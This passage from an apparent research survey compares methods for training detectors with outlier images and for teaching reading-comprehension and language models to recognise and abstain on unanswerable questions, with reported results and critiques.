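Greedy selection was worse than random selection in every column, sometimes by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues did find gains from greedy selection, and differences in setup may explain why. They chose a difficulty setting for each dataset, whereas Jiang and colleagues ran every rival method with default settings and used a smaller collection of outliers. If greedy selection needs careful tuning to beat random selection, it is a risky default. POEM also lost its advantage with the smaller collection, and its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images was only 63.4%, compared with 75.5% for DOS.

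Outliers evidently work best when they are both varied and hard. Random selection gives variety but includes many easy outliers, while greedy selection gives hard outliers that are too similar. DOS chose outliers that were about as hard as the greedy ones but much more varied, and it beat both methods.

DOS's average advantage did not hold for every kind of outlier. With the web images and the extra class, it lowered the share of accepted outliers from 38.1% to 8.2% on one collection of room and building photographs, but on Places365 scenes it did slightly worse than random selection, at 59.6% against 54.9%.

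Training on outliers has less room to improve large pretrained models. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, to recognise the ten ImageNet classes. The best method without outliers accepted 9.45% of test outliers. Adding the extra class reduced this to 5.66% with random selection, 7.44% with greedy selection and 3.41% with DOS.

Selection made almost no difference in another comparison where all methods used the same outlier collection. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, fine-tuned already trained networks, using Tiny ImageNet as the outliers for CIFAR. On CIFAR-100, the false positive rate was 27.86% with random outliers and the energy loss, 27.58% with NTOM and 26.50% with POEM. On ImageNet, with a much larger collection, the rates were 66.94%, 66.32%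 and 67.81%, respectively. Selection may have less influence in fine-tuning because training is short and starts from a network whose features are already settled.

### Altering and inventing outliers

Selection can only pick outliers that are already in the collection, so Zhu and colleagues extended the collection with a method called DivOE. It takes some of the real outliers in each batch and changes their pixels, within a limit, in the direction that most increases the outlier penalty. DivOE uses the same kind of search as ACET but starts from photographs instead of noise. It leaves the rest of the batch unaltered because altering every outlier could make detection worse.

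Zhu and colleagues report that DivOE lowered the false positive rate of plain outlier exposure from 13.76% to 11.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.67% to 24.80% on CIFAR-100. Adding DivOE to NTOM and POEM also helped, by one to three points.

An independent rerun was less favourable to DivOE. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) used the published code with 300,000 web images as outliers. Plain outlier exposure beat DivOE on CIFAR-10 (6.21% against 7.15%, where lower is better) and CIFAR-100 (42.12% against 44.21%), but DivOE won on a small-image version of ImageNet (35.52% against 39.72%). The paper tested DivOE as a rival to its own method, which is a reason for some caution, but plain outlier exposure was a rival too. DivOE's benefit probably depends on the outlier collection, as the web images may already cover much of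 what the alterations add to Tiny ImageNet.

Other methods use no collected outliers. VOS, by Du and colleagues (2022), models where each class lies among the network's internal features and draws artificial points from the sparse region around it. Because these points are lists of feature values, the method avoids the difficulty of generating realistic images.

In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, VOS had a false positive rate of 34.30% on CIFAR-10 and 70.87% on CIFAR-100. An ordinary network with an energy score and no outliers had 32.82% and 71.93%. VOS therefore gave almost no improvement, and did far worse than training on real outliers. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which proposes another way of drawing artificial points, identifies the main difficulty as generating outliers that are both varied and distinct from ordinary data.

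Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, made it practical to generate whole outlier images. Dream-OOD, by Du and colleagues (2023), was an early example. *RODEO* (2025) compared several sources of outliers, including Dream-OOD-style prompts and its own method, which generates outliers suited to each dataset.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | Head CT scans | Brain MRI scans | Industrial defects |
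|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 45.3 | 41.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 | 90.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 64.6 |
| Dream-OOD-style prompts | 58.2 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Generated to suit the dataset | 87.4 | 99.4 | 87.3 | 76.3 | 61.5 |

On CIFAR-10, training on ImageNet photographs worked as well as training on the tailored images. On head scans, training on everyday photographs, which are obviously not scans, was barely better than training on noise, while the tailored images raised the score by more than 25 points. When an attacker altered the test images, the score for head scans was 1.3 with ImageNet photographs and 68.6 with the tailored images. Real outliers are therefore a strong choice when they resemble the ordinary data in style, and generated ones are most useful when no such collection exists. The defect images are an exception, because ImageNet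 photographs did slightly better there.

### Near and far outliers as training data

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested whether near outliers teach more than far ones in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained CIFAR-100 networks with house numbers (far), CIFAR-10 photographs (closer) or generated images that they designed to be closer still as outliers. They then tested the networks on Tiny ImageNet, which they had not used in training.

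They made the near outliers with a GAN whose training contained two additional terms. One rewarded images that looked similar to the training photographs, according to a network-based measure of visual similarity. The other rewarded disagreement among six trained classifiers, calculated as

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose two classifiers choose between two classes. If one is certain of the first class and the other of the second, their average prediction is evenly split and has an entropy of 0.69. Each classifier's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both classifiers are evenly split, the average prediction and each classifier's own prediction all have an entropy of 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. The term therefore favours images on which the classifiers contradict one another over images on which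 they are all unsure.

Mukhoti and colleagues also discarded generated images with very low disagreement, which might belong to a real class, and those with very high disagreement, which might be too far from the data. The near outliers they made this way from ImageNet contained oddly arranged patches of familiar objects, and nobody could say what the images showed. They are degenerate inputs in much the same way as a sentence with its words out of order.

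| Training outliers | ResNet-50, AUROC on Tiny ImageNet | Wide ResNet, AUROC on Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50, AUROC on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 0.818 | 0.810 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.828 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Generated near outliers | 0.844 | 0.856 | 0.870 |

The order was the same for both architectures, although CIFAR-10 was only slightly ahead of house numbers with the Wide ResNet. The near outliers also improved detection of house numbers, which are far outliers, so the benefit extended beyond hard cases. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

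This is good evidence that near outliers work better than narrow collections of far ones. It is weaker evidence against the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, because house numbers and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each and the experiment did not include a large, varied collection. The generated images also worked, whereas those of Lee and colleagues had largely failed. The disagreement term and the filtering may explain the difference, but no experiment compared the two generators directly.

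Near outliers can cause problems when they are very close to the ordinary classes. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even a carefully chosen collection may not match the fine distinctions between ordinary classes and near outliers, and that making one classifier handle many kinds of outlier can reduce its accuracy on ordinary data. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, training on random web images with the energy loss lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 75.6% to 68.7%. Accuracy was 75.1% when randomly selected images were used with the extra class instead, so the drop depended heavily on the form of the penalty.

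Hendrycks and colleagues had already found a drawback in concentrating on hard outliers. When they gave more weight to the outliers that were difficult for their network, it got better at detecting the hardest anomalies but slightly worse at detecting noise and other images without realistic local detail, though they give no figures. A likely reason for the decline is that noise is easy to reject early in training, so the weighting soon gives it little influence and nothing stops the network from becoming more confident about it. Images of house numbers, by contrast, share edges and shapes with photographs, which may be why Mukhoti and colleagues' near outliers made them easier to detect.

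## Unanswerable questions in reading comprehension

Image classifiers can learn a lot from outliers that look almost like ordinary photographs. The equivalent for text is a fluent question that a passage seems to answer but doesn't. In reading comprehension, a model receives a passage and a question and must either select the answer from the passage or report that there is none. A question counts as unanswerable if the passage doesn't answer it, even if the answer is common knowledge.

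The first version of SQuAD, which Feng and colleagues used for input reduction, contained only answerable questions. A model could do well on it by selecting whichever words seemed most related to the question, without checking that they answered it. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) therefore added 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same Wikipedia articles to create SQuAD 2.0.

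### Three kinds of unanswerable question

The easiest way to make an unanswerable question is to pair an existing question with another paragraph from the same article that shares many words with the question. *AGent* (Tran, Do et al., 2023) used a similar method to pair "What is the atomic number for oxygen?" with a passage about early estimates of atomic mass. The passage contains the numbers 8 and 16 but doesn't give an atomic number.

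Another way to make an unanswerable question is to edit an answerable one by rule. Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) introduced rules that replace names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their antonyms. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) uses such rules to change "east" to "west" in a question about the body of water to the east of a region. The passage describes only what lies to the east and south, so it doesn't answer the edited question.

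For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers read each paragraph with its existing questions and wrote up to five new questions that the paragraph could not answer. One paragraph on American wildlife law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a careless reader might answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

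Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested three models on each kind, mixed with ordinary questions. About half of the test questions were unanswerable. The table gives F1 scores. On an unanswerable question, a model scores 100 for abstaining and 0 for anything else.

| Model | Mismatched paragraphs | Rule-based edits | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
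| DocQA with ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The human-written questions were by far the hardest. People scored 89.0 on them, more than 21 points above the best model.

These scores measure how easily a model detects each kind of question after training on that same kind, not how well that training prepares it for other kinds. A negative that is easy to detect can still be a useful training example. Gupta and colleagues' shuffled sentences were easy to detect, yet training on them helped against several other kinds of corruption. Finding the best training examples requires experiments that train on one kind of question and test on another.

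### Removing the easy cues

The crowdworkers followed two rules: each question had to be relevant to the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible answer of the type the question asked for. Without the first rule, a model could spot unanswerable questions by counting how many words they share with the paragraph. Without the second, it could spot them by checking whether the paragraph contains anything of the right type. If a question asks which company was founded in 1992 and the paragraph mentions no company, the model can abstain for that reason alone. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite an earlier dataset in which 65% of the unanswerable questions had no plausible answer.

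The plausible answers were effective distractors. When the three models wrongly answered an unanswerable question, 49% to 55% of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer that the worker had marked. For people, the figure was 46%.

*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) describes a similar shift in research on questions about images. An early dataset paired questions with random images, which were usually unrelated. A later one took a question such as "Why is the ground wet?" and searched for a similar-looking image in which the ground was dry.

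Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the human-written questions. Of these, 21 swapped names or numbers and 20 used antonyms, so the rules could have produced at most about two in five. Others added or removed a negation, set a condition that nothing in the paragraph met, or asked for information the paragraph left out.

Seven of the 100 questions turned out to be answerable. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Some errors are hard to avoid, because a worker who tries to write a question that looks answerable will sometimes write one that is. The hardest outlier images in Chen and colleagues' experiments had the same problem. Training on mislabelled questions teaches a model to abstain when it should answer, and testing on them penalises correct answers.

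The two rules also left at least one shortcut open. In their robustness study, Tran and colleagues added a sentence to the passages of answerable questions that nearly repeated the question but contained the word "not". Although the correct answer was still in the passage, F1 fell by 57 to 61 points for three transformers trained on SQuAD 2.0, and on 38% to 45% of the questions the model switched from a correct answer to abstaining. The models had apparently learned to find the sentence most like the question and to abstain if it didn't fit.

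### Searching for misleading passages

AGent is an automatic procedure that improves on simple mismatching by keeping only the pairs that mislead trained models, so its output is a set of mined negatives. For each question in the first version of SQuAD, Tran and colleagues retrieved the ten other passages with the highest word overlap, which gave 975,520 pairs. They trained six models (the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT) on ordinary questions and a random sample of these pairs. They then ran the models on the remaining pairs and kept the 89,432 for which at least two of the six gave an answer.

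This selection also concentrates the label errors, because a model may answer a question precisely because the new passage does contain the answer. To remove such pairs, they calculated a score for each question q:

V(q) = c_a × 0.64^(n_a) − c_u × 0.69^(n_u)

Here n_a is the number of models that answered and c_a is the sum of their confidences, while n_u and c_u are the same for the models that abstained. If two models answer with confidence 0.6 and four abstain with confidence 0.9, the score is −0.32. If all six answer with confidence 0.9, the score is 0.37, so the pair is more likely to be answerable. Tran and colleagues labelled 200 pairs by hand and set the cutoff at the lowest score of any answerable pair. Discarding everything above it left 50,404 pairs. Three experts judged 6% of a sample of 100 to be answerable, about the same as in SQuAD 2.0.

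They then trained the same six kinds of model on either SQuAD 2.0 or the AGent pairs, with ordinary questions in both cases. They tested the models on both datasets, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining two paragraphs), and Natural Questions (real Google searches). The table gives the average F1.

| Test questions | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on AGent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, answerable | 84.6 | 87.0 |
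| SQuAD 2.0, human-written unanswerable | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| AGent pairs from SQuAD | 49.4 | 81.4 |
| HotpotQA, answerable | 51.1 | 63.3 |
| HotpotQA, unanswerable | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| Natural Questions, answerable | 44.3 | 41.1 |
| Natural Questions, unanswerable | 60.6 | 78.7 |

Models trained on the AGent pairs tried to answer about 70% of the human-written unanswerable questions. Models trained on the human-written questions transferred better to the AGent pairs but still answered about half of them, so neither kind can replace the other.

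The AGent pairs did have an advantage on the other two datasets. On HotpotQA, they led to better results on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so the gain can't be due to more frequent abstention. On Natural Questions, the score on answerable questions fell slightly, so more frequent abstention might explain at least part of the gain. In both datasets, as in the AGent pairs, the unanswerable questions come with passages that lack the answer, whereas the SQuAD 2.0 workers wrote new questions to fit a passage.

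Word overlap probably remained a cue despite the search. When Tran and colleagues misspelled four words in each answerable question, the F1 of a RoBERTa model trained on AGent pairs fell from 88.6 to 34.5, while that of one trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell only from 86.1 to 56.8. A misspelled word no longer matches the passage, which may lead a model trained on mismatched pairs to predict that the answer is missing, but Tran and colleagues do not establish the cause.

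### Removing the passage entirely

Degenerate inputs, such as blank passages, can be useful for teaching a classifier to recognize unanswerable questions. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a passage answers a question. One learned from SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions with their original passages, and the other from the same questions with blank passages. Both also learned from the same answerable questions with their passages.

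On new human-written questions with passages, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.947 after training with the original passages and 0.923 after training with blank ones. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 0.934 and 0.904. The original passages worked better, but blank ones taught most of the same distinction. With a simpler way of fitting the classifier, blank passages worked slightly better for Gemma.

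This result is much better than the AGent models' result on human-written questions, but the two experiments differ in important ways. Zhang and colleagues left the language models unchanged and trained only a small classifier, so the models probably already had much of the relevant knowledge. They also chose which layer to read using human-written examples that included passages.

### Generating unanswerable questions

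Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained a model to imitate the crowdworkers who wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. They paired answerable questions with unanswerable ones whose plausible wrong answer was the correct answer to the answerable question. For example, "Victoria Department of Education" is the correct answer to "What organization runs the public schools in Victoria?" and the plausible wrong answer to the same question about waste management. They used 17,475 such pairs to train a generator that reads a passage and an answerable question and rewrites the question to make it unanswerable. It rewrote the question about schools as "what organization never runs the public schools in victoria?"

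They then trained BERT on answerable questions and about 69,000 generated ones, and afterwards on SQuAD 2.0 alone. They repeated this with questions retrieved from other articles and with rule-based edits in place of the generated questions. Human raters also judged 100 retrieved and 100 generated questions.

| Negatives in the first round | Judged unanswerable | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No first round | – | 77.4 |
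| Questions retrieved from other articles | 96% | 77.8 |
| Rule-based edits | – | 78.5 |
| Generated questions | 65% | 79.3 |

The retrieved questions were almost all unanswerable but hardly helped. The generated ones helped most, although about a third were answerable. The raters scored the questions from 1 to 3 for relevance to the passage and the original question, giving the retrieved ones 1.52 and the generated ones 2.95. Relevance seems to have mattered more than correct labels, though the second round may have undone some of the damage from wrong labels.

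This experiment tests what each kind adds to human-written questions, and the generator had an advantage because it was trained on the same dataset. Tripling the number of generated questions made little difference, raising F1 only to 79.6. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) also produced about 70,000 negatives by mismatching passages and replacing names, but found no significant benefit from using more than 8,000.

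### Teaching a model to notice changed names

Training BERT on unanswerable questions written by people makes it less likely to keep its answer when a name in the question changes, as it did when "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline". When BERT had trained only on answerable questions, Welbl and colleagues used a small search to find a replacement name that left its answer unchanged for 70% of questions. After BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes human-written unanswerable questions, the figure was 34%, but a larger search raised it to 54.7%.

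They tried two remedies. Both add questions with replaced names to the training data and teach the model to respond that there is no answer. One chooses the new names at random, while the other searches for names that mislead the current model. They tested both on SQuAD 2.0 and on NewsQA, a similar dataset built from news articles.

| Training | SQuAD 2.0, search succeeds | SQuAD 2.0, F1 on answerable questions | NewsQA, search succeeds | NewsQA, F1 on answerable questions |
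|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1 | 37.3% | 53.1 |
| With random names | 18.9% | 72.2 | 20.8% | 53.6 |
| With searched names | 28.3% | 76.4 | 29.1% | 50.4 |

Training on random names protected models against the search better than training on what the search found. Hein and colleagues found the opposite with image noise. On SQuAD 2.0, part of the advantage may come from models abstaining too often, since F1 on answerable questions fell by nearly five points. That can't explain the NewsQA result, where random names were better on both measures.

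Welbl and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the examples found by the search. The design of the experiment may also have contributed. During training, the search replaced only one name and tried at most 32 alternatives. When it found nothing, the model was trained on an ordinary example, so it was trained on fewer altered questions as it improved. Even a random name produces a relevant question with a plausible wrong answer, so a search can improve on random names less than it can improve on noise.

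Both remedies also worked with names absent from training. The search succeeded on 51.7% of questions after ordinary training, 20.7% after training with random names and 23.8% after training with names found by the search.

Training with random names also improved answers to ordinary questions. Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on passages that each contained only one number, so that it could answer "how many" questions without close reading. Adding questions with replaced names to its training data raised its F1 on passages with several numbers from 48.0 to 58.9.

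### Results from current models

*SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested language models on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, of which 5,010 were officially unanswerable. It also fine-tuned three open models on 87,000 examples from the training set. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained.

| Model | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
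| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1% | 11.9% |

Claude and Gemini each abstained on only about 3% of the answerable questions, so their low error rates did not come from refusing everything. Fine-tuning greatly improved the open models, bringing even the smallest close to Gemini.

Many of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the dataset. Sekharan and colleagues gave another language model the passages, the questions labelled unanswerable, and the answers Claude and Gemini had given to them, but not the labels. This judge accepted 385 of Claude's 426 answers and 517 of Gemini's 564 as complete and supported by the passage. If it was right every time, between 8% and 10% of the questions labelled unanswerable have an answer, which is consistent with the seven in 100 that Rajpurkar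 and colleagues found by hand. Claude and Gemini would then have made real errors on less than 1% of the questions labelled unanswerable. But the judge may interpret questions as loosely as the models it assesses, and no person checked its decisions.

The fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B answered only 5.4% of these questions, possibly fewer than can be answered from the passages. It may have learned to reproduce some of the crowdworkers' mistakes.

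A model that scores well on SQuAD 2.0 may still fail to notice a missing answer in another format. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. Removing the correct answer from the choices raised the abstention rate by only five percentage points on average.

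## Synthetic unanswerable problems in the training of language models

Fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0 made Sekharan and colleagues' models abstain more often, but many language models also go through reinforcement learning, which can undo this effect. In this training, a model attempts each problem, a program scores the attempts, and the model learns to make high-scoring attempts more often. If only correct answers score, the model is never rewarded for abstaining. Researchers have therefore added unanswerable problems, mostly made by editing solvable ones, and rewarded the model for declining to answer them.

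### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns c. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected rewards are

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: c

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's probability of being right, p, is greater than a threshold, c. Training that rewards only correct answers sets c to 0, so even a guess with a one in a thousand chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". With c = 0.4, the model should abstain unless its chance of being right is greater than 40%.

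A penalty for wrong answers has the same effect. If abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k, answering pays when p − k(1 − p) is positive, which means p > k/(1 + k). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore set thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes scoring benchmarks this way and stating the threshold in the instructions, because many of them give no credit for abstaining. (It prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that would set the threshold at 67%.)

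*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that it directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Editing a problem until it has no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They started from 40,307 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to make them unanswerable. They gave it an example of each of five kinds of edit.

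| Edit | Original problem | Unanswerable version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete key information | Parents donate $10 for the first kilometre of a 5-kilometre race and double the amount for each further kilometre | The problem no longer gives the length of the race |
| Make key information vague | Nadine has 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones | Nadine has "more than 20" white pebbles |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes | The machine makes 30 cans every 0 minutes |
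| Ask about an unrelated object | Brittany, Alex and Jamy share 600 marbles, and the question is how many Alex has | The question is how many Johnson has |
| Remove the question | "How old is Jennifer's sister now?" | "How?" |

The instructions required o3-mini to avoid giveaway words such as "unspecified", to try solving each edited problem, and to edit it again if it still had an answer. They also allowed it to leave a problem unchanged if no edit would look natural.

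One of the problems concerns a row of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, beginning with 1. Someone erases a number, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. This average must be close to the middle of the row, so the row has about 70 numbers. The count of remaining numbers must also be a multiple of 17 to produce the fraction 7/17, so 68 numbers remain. The row ran from 1 to 69 and added up to 2,415. The remaining numbers add up to 68 × 35 7/17 = 2,408, so the erased number is 7.

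The edited version leaves out that the row begins with 1, and then four rows fit:

| Row | Erased number |
|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 7 |
| 10 to 61 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 37 |

A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that the row had 18 numbers and answered 37. After training with SUM, the same model replied that it didn't know, because the starting number and the length of the row were missing. It was right to abstain, but it wrongly claimed that infinitely many combinations would fit.

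Two of the researchers checked 300 edited problems by hand. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits successful, compared with 66.78% for GPT-4o, which often left a problem solvable or broke it in an obvious way. They then used o3-mini to make the training data. If its success rate was the same across that data, about one in eight of the "unanswerable" problems was faulty, and some of those probably taught the model to decline a problem it could solve.

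### Mixing the problems into training

Shi and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for solving an answerable problem or declining an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model assigns probability u to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability p if it is answerable. Answering then earns (1 − u)p on average, and abstaining earns u. When a problem is clearly answerable, u is 0, so a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. This reward therefore teaches a model to decline faulty problems but not to abstain on answerable ones that are too hard for it.

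They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for 200 steps each. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the problems in UMWP, a set of unanswerable maths problems written by people. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it declined 8%. When SUM problems replaced 10% of the training data, it declined 85%.

The table compares each model after ordinary reinforcement learning and after training on the 10% mixture. The first three columns give the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, and the last two give its accuracy on answerable maths problems. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

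| Model | UMWP | SUM test | SelfAware | GSM8K (school maths) | AMC (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

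The three larger models learned to decline most of the unanswerable questions, but their scores on school maths fell by two to five points. The larger drops on AMC are less certain, since that test has only 40 problems. On MATH-500, a broader set of competition-style problems, Llama's score fell by three points and the other three models' scores did not fall.

The smallest model learned almost nothing when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable. It declined about 90% of unanswerable questions when the share was 30%, and about 95% when it was 50%. But at 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Part of this loss may be due to less practice, because the unanswerable problems replaced answerable ones.

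The SelfAware results do not establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge rather than just superficial features of the training problems, because all of the answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question, including the capital of France, would have scored 100% on SelfAware. The test may also be easy. In a separate experiment with Abstain-R1, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 71.2% of SelfAware questions without any special training, so part of the rise from 9% to 99% probably restored behaviour that reinforcement learning had removed.

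### Noticing a fault without abstaining

A small share of unanswerable problems may be enough because the models already detect many of the faults. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on SUM without training them on it. Although prompted not to add assumptions and to say "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, the models abstained on only 16.9% to 54.2% of the unanswerable problems. In some of the other responses, the model invented the missing facts, and in others it kept returning to the same doubt until it ran out of space.

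Liu and colleagues then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked why the problem had no answer. In a large share of the failed cases, the models could explain the fault correctly. A simple classifier could also tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the models' internal activity, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' results with blank passages are consistent with these findings.

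In that case, a model may not need retraining. Liu and colleagues used a classifier to monitor the internal signal while a model reasoned, and prompted the model towards abstaining when the signal was strong. This raised the abstention rate on SUM from 16.90% to 60.92% for the weakest model and from 54.22% to 78.17% for the strongest, and lowered accuracy on answerable problems by less than two points for both. But they fitted the classifier on SUM problems, so the method still relied on examples of this kind.

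### Rewarding the right explanation

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to explain what is missing when it abstains, because "I don't know" alone is not much help to a user who has left out a number by mistake. In one of their examples, the task is to find x² + y, where cos(arctan x) = x but y is never defined. A good response points out that y is undefined, while a poor one abstains but gives an irrelevant reason.

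They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples of reasoning and answers written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The questions came from *AbstentionBench* and covered subjects from mathematics to medicine. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on SUM problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows.

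| Response | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong or missing explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A second language model checked each explanation against a reference. Because needless abstention loses a point, a model with no hope of solving a problem should abstain only if it is sure enough that the problem is faulty. The threshold is 50% if it can explain the fault and 77% if it cannot. Like the reward used by Shi and colleagues, this one scores a guess higher than an honest admission that the problem is too hard for the model.

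The next table shows results on about 2,900 questions from the same sources as the training data, for the full model and for versions trained with one part of the training left out.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
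| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No unanswerable training data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

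Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, and explained more of them correctly. Its ability to explain came mainly from the fine-tuning, since reinforcement learning alone produced many abstentions but few good explanations. The explanation reward added only about five points.

Abstain-R1 preserves the original model's performance on answerable questions, as Liang and colleagues say, but the same training without unanswerable data reached 67.5% accuracy, over ten points higher than Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1 declined to answer a fifth of the answerable questions. If the two trained versions were otherwise equally capable, about half of its extra abstentions were on questions it could have answered correctly.

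Adding five examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's abstention rate from 9.4% to 59.2%. Prompting therefore achieved most of the improvement in abstention without training, though at lower accuracy. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that models often detect a fault but fail to act on it.

The gains were smaller on benchmarks that Liang and colleagues had not used in training. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and needless abstentions rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. On SelfAware, the abstention rate rose from 82.3% to 91.4%.

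### Questions about time

Models trained on unanswerable questions about dates transferred much less well. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) used TimeQA, which pairs long documents with questions whose answers depend on the date. Zhou, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, and it named Pierre Fabre, who according to the dataset was her husband from 1968 to 1974.

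They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on reasoning written by OpenAI's o1 and then applied reinforcement learning. A correct abstention earned one point. An answer to an answerable question earned one point for an exact match and up to one more for overlapping words. Needless abstentions and answers to unanswerable questions earned nothing. When both models saw the full documents, the trained model gave exactly the right response on 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for GPT-4o.

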